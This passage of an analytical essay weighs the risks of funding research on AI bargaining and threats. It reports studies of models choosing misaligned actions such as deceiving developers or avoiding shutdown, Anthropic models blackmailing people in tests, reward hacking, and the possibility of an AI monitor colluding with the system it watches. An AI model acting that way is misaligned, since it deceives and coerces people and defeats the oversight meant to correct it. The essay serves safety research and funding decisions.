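How often AI models give in to pressure varies with the model and the situation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that models played it differently from one another, and that their choices depended on the size of the stakes and on whether the opponent was a human or an AI. The experimenter's wording matters too. In one prompt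 for their tests of surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues told models always to give in to highly effective threats, an instruction that largely determines how often a model will refuse them.

### Does text about bad behavior make models behave badly?

If AI systems pick up habits from what people write about them, papers on threats could teach them to threaten. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this general idea most directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The versions differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems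 behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

The researchers then asked each version 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| What the model read about AI | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
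|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Bad examples made the model worse, but only by six percentage points and only in the situations they described. Good examples improved it by much more, and the improvement extended to situations they did not describe. They also worked better than removing text about AI. Many of them described an AI system that considered the harmful action and decided against it, so the model learned about the action along with a reason to reject it.

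All four versions then went through the same further training, of the kind developers use to make a model helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version with good examples. Even the version with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the damage lasted.

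For research on threats, this is mildly reassuring. A hundred papers of 20,000 tokens each would contain 2 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples to get their six points. The danger would be greater if a developer used the papers in a late stage of training, or if news stories and fiction repeated their most alarming ideas. The study is also limited because the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than bargaining.

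Anthropic's experience with larger models fits these results. The company now thinks that the blackmail came mainly from what its models had learned before safety training, and that safety training did too little to discourage it. In a post quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, it blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Its published experiments support this second explanation less well than the first, because Anthropic did not retrain a model without such text. It did find that training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of this material resembled the blackmail scenario.

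Examples of misconduct may be more dangerous than discussions of it when developers use them to fine-tune a finished model. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can start to act maliciously in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk worked on the original paper about this effect. Its researchers later produced the effect with examples of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and with training data that contained no misconduct. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in early training did not prevent emergent misalignment.

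This suggests treating a theory of threats differently from a large collection of transcripts of models making successful threats. Somebody could fine-tune a model on the transcripts, perhaps just to make it a better negotiator, and end up with a model that is malicious in other ways too. The Center has also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly ask for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to generalize from it.

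The Center has another study directly relevant to threats, on whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. In such a game, a model that tries to harm its opponent earns the same reward as one that only tries to win, so training can't distinguish them. Developers still have a reason to use these games, since *SPIRAL* reports that models improved their scores on reasoning tests by up to 10 percent after playing zero-sum games against themselves. The Center had not published the study's results by the end of 2025, and the first papers listed in its summer 2026 update are on other subjects.

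Even a clear result would leave the Center with a difficult choice. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* rates work to reduce spite as only moderately more likely to do good than harm, partly because competitors might offer an aligned AI system worse deals if they knew it was unlikely to punish them.

### How to test the effect of the research itself

If a new model blackmailed people in half of its test runs, that would be a good reason to worry about the model and perhaps to fund work on the problem. But a funder couldn't tell from this result whether papers about threats had made the blackmail more likely, or whether more papers would make it rarer. To find out, researchers would have to compare AI systems that had access to the research with similar systems that did not.

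The blackmail test is the nearest thing to such a comparison so far. Anthropic published an alarming result, changed its training, and saw the blackmail rate fall to zero. This supports looking for failures and reporting them. However, Anthropic's own checks during training had also found the problem, so the company might have fixed it without publishing anything. The case also provides little evidence about research on credible commitment, which could give threateners a new tool rather than expose a fault for developers to correct.

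A better experiment could borrow the method of Tice and colleagues:

1. Researchers make several copies of one partly trained model. They continue training some copies on published research about threats and commitment, and others on the same amount of unrelated economics.
2. They give every copy the same safety training.
3. They have the copies bargain in new, unpublished scenarios, where each side can bind itself, inspect the other's commitments and make threats.
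4. They count the threats, concessions and executed threats, and record the size of the demands and any harm to outsiders.

The researchers would assign the roles of threatener and target, and vary which side had read the research.

| Who has read the research | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|
| Neither side | The research does not exist |
| Only the threatener | It leaks to a reckless developer |
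| Only the target | Researchers brief a cautious developer in private |
| Both sides | Researchers publish it |

For example, if executed threats rose in the second row and fell in the third, that would favor private briefings over publication. To test whether the way researchers write changes the risk, a third set of copies could read the research rewritten in the style of the good examples, in which AI systems consider a threat and decide against it.

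Researchers would need about 5,300 encounters in each row to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in executed threats from 3 to 4 percent of encounters. They would also need several separately trained copies of the model for each kind of text, because with only one copy they couldn't tell whether its habits came from the text or from chance, even after thousands of games. A full training run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Adding the text only at the end of training would take far less computing, and it had the largest immediate effect in that study.

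Small models may be unable to apply what they read about commitment, so a finding of no effect in them would be only weak evidence about more capable systems. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the effect grows with ability. People could also use the research directly when they design AI agents. To test this, researchers could ask several teams to build negotiating agents, give half the teams the literature, and let the agents bargain with one another.

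## Whether work on bargaining speeds up AI development

Researchers who study how AI models bargain build tests and sometimes new training methods. AI developers could use either to make their models better at a wide range of tasks. This side effect of safety work is called capability spillover. It worries funders who think safety research is short of time, because a project that speeds up the arrival of powerful AI leaves less time to make it safe.

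### How the research could make AI more capable

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and any developer who has one can train a model to score well on it. Training a model to avoid one specific mistake about commitments would probably teach it little else, but training it to reason well about bargaining in general might also make it a better AI researcher.

*SPIRAL* found that training models through competitive games improved their reasoning, so work on this kind of training could also speed up AI development. Researchers need to reproduce the training to learn whether it makes models spiteful, and if they improve it in the process, they will also have improved a method for training reasoning.

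The social skills involved in bargaining can also serve both good and bad ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, makes this point about commitment, punishment and theory of mind. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, helps agents cooperate, but also manipulate and deceive. Punishment upholds social norms but is also used for extortion. The course warns that a misaligned AI system that is good at influencing others would be much more dangerous than one that is not.

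The foundation's answer is differential progress, under which a bargaining project can add something to capabilities and still be worth funding if it does more for safety. Its example is that the number of road deaths depends on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast cars. The foundation admits that it has no clear account of which projects do more for safety, and that few people could have predicted the importance of seat belts before the first crashes. It asks researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose what to study or publish, and to consult safety-minded colleagues.

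*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways AI alignment work could increase risk. Each has a plausible counterpart in bargaining research.

| Problem | How safety work backfires | Possible example from bargaining research |
|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | It advances capabilities more than safeguards | Developers use a bargaining benchmark to train general reasoning |
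| False sense of security | People believe a system is safer than it is | A model passes tests for hasty commitments but still makes them under a deadline |
| Dangerous valley | A system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from, but not safe enough for society | AI negotiators rarely harm their owners but often harm bystanders |
| Bad principal | It helps someone with bad intentions control a system | An extortionist gets an AI agent that reliably follows instructions |

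The relative progress problem can arise in several ways. Safer products may earn more money, which pays for the next generation of models. Researchers may present capabilities work as safety work to get grants. Warnings about powerful AI can also make people want to build it, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were founded partly because of concern about its risks.

Accidental insights can also make AI more capable, but Guest and colleagues think this effect may be small, because so many people are already trying to do that on purpose. They expect funders can reduce all four problems enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. The number of people already working on capabilities is a good reason to expect little spillover from a field with a handful of researchers. But so few researchers may not achieve much for safety either, so the spillover could still outweigh the benefit.

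### The private benchmark

The Center on Long-Term Risk has this worry about its own benchmark, which measures how well AI models can do research on safe Pareto improvements. The tasks include finding places where a long document confuses key concepts, telling serious objections from ones that only sound plausible, and fixing errors in theoretical claims. When the Center published its plans in April 2026, it had found that models were mostly bad at this kind of conceptual reasoning. A model trained on these tasks might also reason better about other subjects, so the Center's default plan is to use the benchmark internally and not to offer it to AI companies as a training target. It is more willing to give the companies' safety teams its tests for specific mistakes about commitments.

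That seems a sensible place to draw the line. Keeping the questions private also keeps them out of training data, where they would make the scores unreliable. But the Center hopes to give many of its open questions to AI assistants, and developers without access to the benchmark can't use it to make those assistants better at the work. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, would probably see this as a real drawback. Dai's list *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) includes the need for philosophically competent AI in AI-assisted safety research.

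Researchers can partly check whether a safety benchmark measures something other than general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks, and treated a correlation below 40 percent as low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, and developers often treat them as measures of alignment. Their correlations with the capability score were 78.7 and 62.1 percent. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

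The models in that study are out of date and neither benchmark tests bargaining, but the same method would work for a bargaining benchmark. A high correlation with general capability would suggest that scores will rise anyway as models improve, which weakens the case for paying someone to raise them. It would not prove that training on the benchmark makes a model more capable in general. If more capable models did worse, the problem would be growing as models improve, and a funder should be more interested. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict the correlations by argument alone, so it makes sense to ask applicants to measure them.

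### When safety results bring deployment forward

Bargaining research could also lead companies to release AI systems sooner, even if it makes no model more capable. The dangerous valley is the clearest case. Suppose an AI negotiator would earn its developer 50 and benefit nobody else, while a serious conflict would cause losses of 1,000, a tenth of them to the developer. On average, the developer gains from release if the chance of conflict is below 50 percent, but the world as a whole gains only if it is below 5 percent.

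Now suppose research cuts the chance of conflict from 60 to 20 percent. The developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld, and the world faces an expected loss of 200 for a gain of 50. If the research had cut the chance to 2 percent, the expected loss would have been only 20. Partial success can therefore be worse than none, unless somebody else can block the release. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator do so.

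Dai (2025) makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while a problem they clearly understand, which Dai calls legible, remains unsolved. They may deploy despite an illegible problem because they don't notice or understand it. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

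Threats between AI systems are probably still obscure to most company leaders. If so, few of them are delaying a release because of commitment races, and Dai's argument supports this research for now. That could change if the Center persuades developers to take the subject seriously. Dai warns that if other illegible problems remain, work on a problem can quickly go from helpful to harmful once others have made it legible.

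The best reply to Dai is that leaders may not wait even for problems they understand. A commenter on Dai's essay pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. If leaders would deploy anyway, solving a visible problem makes the deployed system safer and does little to bring deployment forward. However, a single contract doesn't show that companies never delay a release, and even short delays matter here. Dai also discusses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply that solving visible problems can build the skills needed for obscure ones. Simple tests of today's models might build such skills for bargaining research.

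Another commenter thought that fear of advancing capabilities had done more to deprive the field of good ideas than to slow AI down. Someone else had the opposite impression but conceded that either claim would be hard to study objectively.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a more radical argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher, so it would make her fall worse. They argue that AI safety may work in the same way:

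1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the first step. Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of damage, and a safety measure would delay the failure until it would do 30. If failure is certain, the measure triples the damage. If the measure also has a three-in-four chance of preventing failure, the expected damage falls to 7.5.

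Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good. Safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and each improvement is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. This makes some failure likely over a long enough period, but it doesn't show that an early small failure is better than a late large one. They concede part of this with the example of a terrorist who is going to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but they accept that it is still right to save it.

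Cappelen and colleagues' argument also has less force against measures that reduce the harm from a failure than against measures that make failure less likely. Surrogate goals and renegotiation are closer to the first kind. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary harm-reducing measures unless they encourage faster development. They note that AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up progress. The remaining dispute is about how much these measures would speed up development.

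### What it costs to bring AI forward by an hour

Any spillover from bargaining research would add to progress that is already accelerating. The best measurement is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems that Anthropic gave access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

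Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so at least one leading company takes this kind of spillover seriously.

Any speed-up from a few bargaining researchers looks negligible compared with a doubling, but the benefits of their work are small too, and a funder has to weigh the two against each other. Suppose that delaying powerful AI by a month would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A month has about 720 hours, so bringing AI forward by one hour raises the risk by about 1.4 in a million. A project that cuts the risk of catastrophic conflict by 1 in a million would then do more harm than good if it brought AI forward by more than about 43 minutes.

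All of these figures are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to each of them. The value of delay is especially uncertain. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, Rob Wiblin says that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. If a month's delay removes one percent of the risk, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points at the low end of that range and 0.5 at the high end. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the results in chances per million.

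| Assumption changed | Added risk from faster AI | Reduction in conflict risk | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| A month's delay cuts risk by 0.001 points | 0.014 | 1 | +0.99 |
| A month's delay cuts risk by 0.5 points | 6.9 | 1 | −5.9 |
| The project brings AI forward by ten minutes | 0.23 | 1 | +0.77 |
| The project brings AI forward by a day | 33 | 1 | −32 |
| The project cuts conflict risk by 10 in a million | 1.4 | 10 | +8.6 |
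| A month's delay raises risk by 0.05 points | −0.7 | 1 | +1.7 |

The last row covers the case where delay is dangerous, for instance because it lets a less careful developer catch up. In the table, all catastrophes count as equally bad, and earlier AI counts as bad only because it is riskier. On some moral views, though, faster AI is good for its own sake.

METR's findings help estimate how many minutes a project might plausibly add. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI can double the overall pace of research only if it speeds up researchers far more, perhaps tenfold. In Cotra's simple model, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research speeds up only with the square root of labor.

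Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and AI makes each of them ten times as fast. One more person working without AI would add 0.01% to their total labor and speed up their research by about 0.005%. Over a year, that would bring AI forward by at most 26 minutes. A bargaining researcher whose work was a tenth as useful for capabilities would bring it forward by less than three minutes, adding about 6 in 100 million to the risk.

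A single good idea could matter much more. Suppose a project finds a training method that speeds up AI progress by 0.1 percent, three months before others would have found it. That boost is a thousandth of the one METR estimated, but it brings AI forward by about two hours and adds 3 in a million to the risk, three times the project's benefit. If this is the only spillover, the project does more good than harm as long as the chance of such a discovery is below one in three.

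Faster progress changes these figures in both directions. If the pace doubles, an advance that would have saved two hours saves only one, but each hour may be worth more because safety researchers and evaluators have fewer left. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

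A one-in-three chance of producing a useful training method is far-fetched for most theoretical work on threats. It is more plausible for a project that trains agents against each other and publishes its methods, so a funder should require a larger expected benefit before supporting such a project.

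## What different ethical views count as harm

Someone who hopes that AI will cure fatal diseases could accept every estimate of capability spillover and still welcome the faster AI progress. People also disagree about whether other effects of research on threats are harmful, even when they agree on how large those effects are.

### Five results and five moral views

People who agree about what the research will do can still judge the results by very different standards:

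- Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, and they count the happiness of people who would not otherwise exist.
- People with suffering-focused views think that preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering, matters much more than creating happiness.
- People with person-affecting views care about how an outcome affects particular people, usually those who are already alive.
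- People with rights-based views think that everyone has claims, for instance not to be killed or coerced, which larger gains to others do not automatically override.
- Some people give moral weight to AI systems, meaning that they think an AI system's own interests could matter. They can combine this with any of the other views.

The table gives the verdict that each view most naturally supports if nothing else changes.

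| Result | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Person-affecting | Rights-based | Moral weight for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer executed threats | Good | Very good | Good if the victims are people alive now | Good | Good |
| Larger concessions | Depends on who would use the resources better | Often worth it to prevent executed threats | Bad if people alive now pay for them | Bad | Partly a transfer between AI systems |
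| A larger surviving civilization | Good if its lives are good on balance | Unclear, possibly bad | Good if people alive now survive | Good if people alive now survive | Depends on how it treats AI systems |
| Earlier advanced AI | Bad if it adds risk | Probably bad | Often good | Bad if it endangers people without their consent | Unclear |
| Less power for human-aligned AI | Disputed | Probably bad | Bad | Bad if humans lose control of their lives | Disputed |

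Reducing the number of executed threats is the goal that comes closest to satisfying every ethical view. But a strict person-affecting view gives little reason to worry about a threat to create suffering minds in the far future, because the victims don't exist yet. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by accepting the Asymmetry. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni describes this as the view that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral.

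### How bad is a concession?

In the most favorable case of the earlier example, better proof of commitment led to one fewer executed threat and 31 more concessions. If only these outcomes matter, that is an improvement only when an executed threat is more than 31 times as bad as a concession.

People can reasonably disagree about that ratio. If the threats are to create vast numbers of suffering minds, someone with a suffering-focused view might put it at 1,000 and accept the extra concessions. Someone who cares most about which values shape the future might put it at 10, because each concession gives whoever is willing to make threats more control over the future.

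Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how groups with different values might share the future, argues that many moral views weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, so executed threats could cancel most of the future's value even if they used only a small share of its resources. But it also argues that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

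How much such a loss matters depends on what the resources are for. When A gives way in the negotiation over a successor, its share falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. That may be nearly enough if A's values are easy to satisfy, but if value grows in proportion to resources, as total utilitarians tend to think, A loses three-fifths of the value it would have had with 50 percent.

Concessions can also do harm on a suffering-focused view. If A would have used its share to prevent suffering and B would not, giving in to B could lead to more suffering later. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 makes sense only if B will do little harm with what it gains.

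If both A and B are AI systems whose interests matter, B's gain partly offsets A's loss. Someone with a rights-based view could accept that and still object to the coercion. In an example from Forethought, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources for uses he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

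### When survival might be bad

A concession that keeps the doomsday device from going off may also save a civilization, and ethical views differ on whether that is good. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) describes a future in which 99 percent of a vast population is very well off and 1 percent suffers greatly. Someone who gives happy lives and lives of suffering equal weight gets 99 − 1 = 98 and calls this future excellent. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight gets 99 − 100 = −1 and would prefer that it never happened.

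This makes ordinary work against extinction look doubtful to people with suffering-focused views. Gloor guesses that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe has an 80 to 93 percent chance of merely delaying the settlement of space. Preventing all such catastrophes would then make settlement 10 to 20 percent more likely, which would also raise the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Gloor tentatively concludes that the gain in stability does not outweigh this added risk.

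This view does not imply that its holders should want the device to go off. Gloor argues that they should not increase the risk of extinction, and should try to reduce suffering in ways that respect what others value. A war might also leave survivors who rebuild with worse values and politics. But people with this view have little reason to fund a project just because it helps civilization survive, and some may see that as a reason against funding it.

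The number of future people matters much less on a person-affecting view. If the device spares everyone alive today but prevents a trillion future lives, it does little harm on a strict version of the view.

### Who gains from earlier AI

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the person-affecting case for speed. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching still raises life expectancy if

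(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to develop the technology quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. Someone who agrees might welcome bargaining research that happened to make AI more capable but object to safety results that persuaded companies to skip the pause.

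Even on a person-affecting view, the benefit and harm of getting AI sooner can be close in size. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could prevent all these deaths, getting it an hour sooner would save about 7,000 people. Under the earlier assumption that a month's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, getting it an hour sooner also raises that risk by 1.4 in a million. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that is about 11,000 expected deaths, so the extra speed does more harm than good. The reverse is true if a month's delay cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

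Total utilitarians would accept delay much more readily. If a good civilization would last a billion years, a month is one 12-billionth of that, so they would wait a month for almost any reduction in the risk of losing it. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, points out that people who value the human species for its own sake would accept a 100-year delay in curing aging if it made extinction one percentage point less likely, although billions of people would die in the meantime.

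Someone with a rights-based view may reject Bostrom's method of adding up years of life. The same arithmetic would justify killing 96 of every 100 people to give the other four 1,400 years each, since 4 × 1,400 years is more than 100 × 40 years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want AI early than people who are young and comfortable, so any arrival date exposes somebody to a risk they would not have chosen.

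Häggström's *Full speed ahead* treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom's own position is more cautious. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it could be one voice among several in a moral parliament.

Bostrom's calculation also leaves out digital minds. Developing AI earlier could create them sooner, perhaps before anyone knew whether they could suffer or how to treat them well.

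### Who should hold power

A new way to prove commitments might help ruthless AI systems take resources from systems that share human values. Barnett argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to regret this. They care about well-being or satisfied preferences, whoever has them, and sophisticated AI systems may well be conscious even without sharing human goals. Systems trained largely on human writing might also pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Few humans are utilitarians, so AI that served human preferences might not produce much well-being by utilitarian standards.

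Barnett quotes the opposite view from Paul Christiano, who thinks an unaligned future could be like an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its equivalent of profit. Their disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on which AI systems would be conscious and what those systems would want.

For total utilitarians, the value of preventing human extinction depends on how humanity would die out, according to *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*. Barnett expects that AI systems that replaced humanity would build a civilization, whereas an asteroid would leave nobody to do so. The question is simpler on a person-affecting view, because AI that shares human preferences is more likely to keep people alive and improve their lives.

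Gloor thinks alignment is probably good from a suffering-focused view, because a compassionate AI would avoid causing needless suffering, for example in the simulations it ran. But an AI that almost has human values could do more harm than one with unrelated goals. If it wanted to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstood happiness, it might fill the universe with miserable ones. Others could also try to coerce an AI that cares about people by threatening to harm those people. Gloor rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers ignore these dangers, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them.

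Successful alignment could also preserve human moral failings. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that AI aligned with today's values might lock in society's failure to prioritize preventing suffering.

People who give moral weight to AI systems have a further reason for doubt. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity. Surrogate goals may create this conflict. If developers protect people by making an AI system truly dread the creation of a platinum sphere, and the system can suffer, then carrying out a threat to make the sphere would still harm the system. A system that only responds as if it dreaded the sphere might avoid this problem.

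### Is more cooperative AI valuable for everyone?

In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that making powerful AI systems more cooperative is "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". It argued that conflict could destroy civilization, make other disasters more likely, or waste so many resources that the future falls far short of its potential. These are reasons to prevent conflict even for people with no special concern about suffering. The Center acknowledged that the work is more clearly important to people who have that concern.

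Cooperation can also help groups with different values get more of what they want. Forethought gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. Both might do much better by building a single society of blissful, wise people than by splitting their resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that people who want to reduce suffering could benefit from such deals too. Without a deal, opposing groups' efforts can cancel out. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying against space exploration to prevent suffering while another lobbies for it.

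DiGiovanni considers research on cooperative AI arguably more robust than alignment work for reducing s-risks. This judgment is reasonable for work that prevents destructive conflict, but less convincing for cooperativeness in general.

Collusion is cooperation that harms others. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches that cooperation between AI agents can be bad in itself, and that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. Suppose a developer uses one AI system to monitor another. Both systems might do better if the monitor ignored the other's misconduct, and a system trained to find mutually beneficial deals could find that deal.

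Peace between harmful parties can also do harm. Suppose two AI systems share 100 units of computing power, each unit causes outsiders one unit of suffering, and a war would destroy 40 units of computing power. Peace then leads to 100 units of suffering instead of 60, so outsiders are worse off under peace unless the war itself would cause them at least 40 units of suffering.

Making an AI system more cooperative can also make it give in, as when a cautious A lets B take 60 in the split-100 game. This benefits people who share B's values, but those who share A's may wish that researchers had not changed A.

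Two sides also sometimes have little to gain from a deal with each other. Forethought imagines two people who both value worship but have different gods. No act of worship would satisfy both, so although they seem to have much in common, either might gain more from a deal with an environmentalist. They would still benefit from avoiding a war.

The Center's claim is much easier to defend if it covers only projects that prevent threats from being carried out without changing the parties' demands, their power or how they treat outsiders. Gloor similarly argues that nearly all value systems benefit if people remove a source of suffering from an otherwise good future in a highly targeted way. The Center for Reducing Suffering also thinks virtually all views can agree on reducing s-risks if all else is equal. But a project that makes AI systems more cooperative in general may change many other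 things too.

### How to check a project against several moral views

A worldview-robustness check tests whether a project looks good to people with different moral views when they all use the same forecast. A funder could carry it out as follows:

1. Write down what the project is likely to change, with rough numbers, before anyone judges the results.
2. Choose several moral views, including some that the researchers reject, and ask people who hold those views to apply them.
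3. For each view, judge how good or bad each result is compared with the others.
4. Add up the results for each view, and find out how far its judgments would have to change to reverse the total.
5. If the project looks bad on some view, find the result responsible, try to redesign the project without it, and repeat the check.

The ratios in this example are invented. The first project is the technique that leads to one fewer executed threat and 31 more concessions. The second gives every target a perfect surrogate goal, so threateners still carry out 3 threats but destroy nothing the targets originally cared about. In each row, one unit is how bad a single concession is on that view.

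| What the person cares about most | Executed threat compared with a concession | Better proof of commitment | Surrogate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 − 31 = +969 | +3,000 |
| Which values shape the future | 10 to 1 | 10 − 31 = −21 | +30 |
| The welfare of AI targets | 100 to 1 | 100 − 31 = +69 | 0 |

Surrogate goals get 0 in the last row because an AI target that truly dreads the sphere suffers as much from the new threats as from the old ones. If developers could produce the same behavior without the dread, the figure would be +300 and the project would look good on all three views. The technique for proving commitments is harder to fix because the problem is the extra concessions themselves.

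The rows use different units, so the values in a column can't be added together. To decide whether +969 on one view outweighs −21 on another, a funder needs credences in the views and a method for combining them.

Agreement between the views is also no evidence that the forecast is right. In this example, everyone assumes that surrogate goals leave the number of threats and refusals unchanged. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely outcomes. In one, the project makes three executed threats harmless. In the other, developers who rely on surrogate goals build more aggressive agents, which adds four harmful executed threats. On average the project then adds half a harmful executed threat, and people holding any of the three views should oppose it. Adding more moral views to the check would not reveal the mistake. In DiGiovanni's terms, the check tests outcome robustness but assumes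 implementation robustness.

A funder can reduce this problem by asking someone who doubts the project to write a second forecast, then repeating the check with it. If the verdicts change with the forecast but hardly differ between moral views, the funder should pay for an experiment to test which forecast is more accurate. If the verdicts differ between moral views under both forecasts, an experiment is unlikely to settle the matter.

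## Dividing money among moral views: parliaments, bargaining and vetoes

When people accept the same forecast but still disagree about a project, a funder has to decide how much each moral view should count. Philosophers call this the problem of moral uncertainty. They have proposed several solutions, which may lead a funder to support quite different projects.

In this example, a funder has one budget and four possible projects. The first would develop and publish general theory about how AI systems can bind themselves. The second would work on defusing threats, for instance with surrogate goals. The third would build a benchmark of bargaining skill, and the fourth is ordinary pandemic preparedness. The percentages are the funder's credences, or how likely the funder thinks each moral view is to be right.

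| Project | Total utilitarian (40%) | Suffering-focused (20%) | Person-affecting (25%) | Rights-based (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open commitment theory | 4 | −6 | 0 | −2 |
| Defusing threats | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bargaining benchmark | −2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Each score is the good that spending the whole budget on one project would do, by the standards of that view. A negative score means that people who hold the view expect net harm. The figures are invented, but disagreements of this kind are realistic. For example, the benchmark might make advanced AI arrive sooner, which is bad if it adds risk and good if it saves people who are alive now.

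### Methods that pick one project

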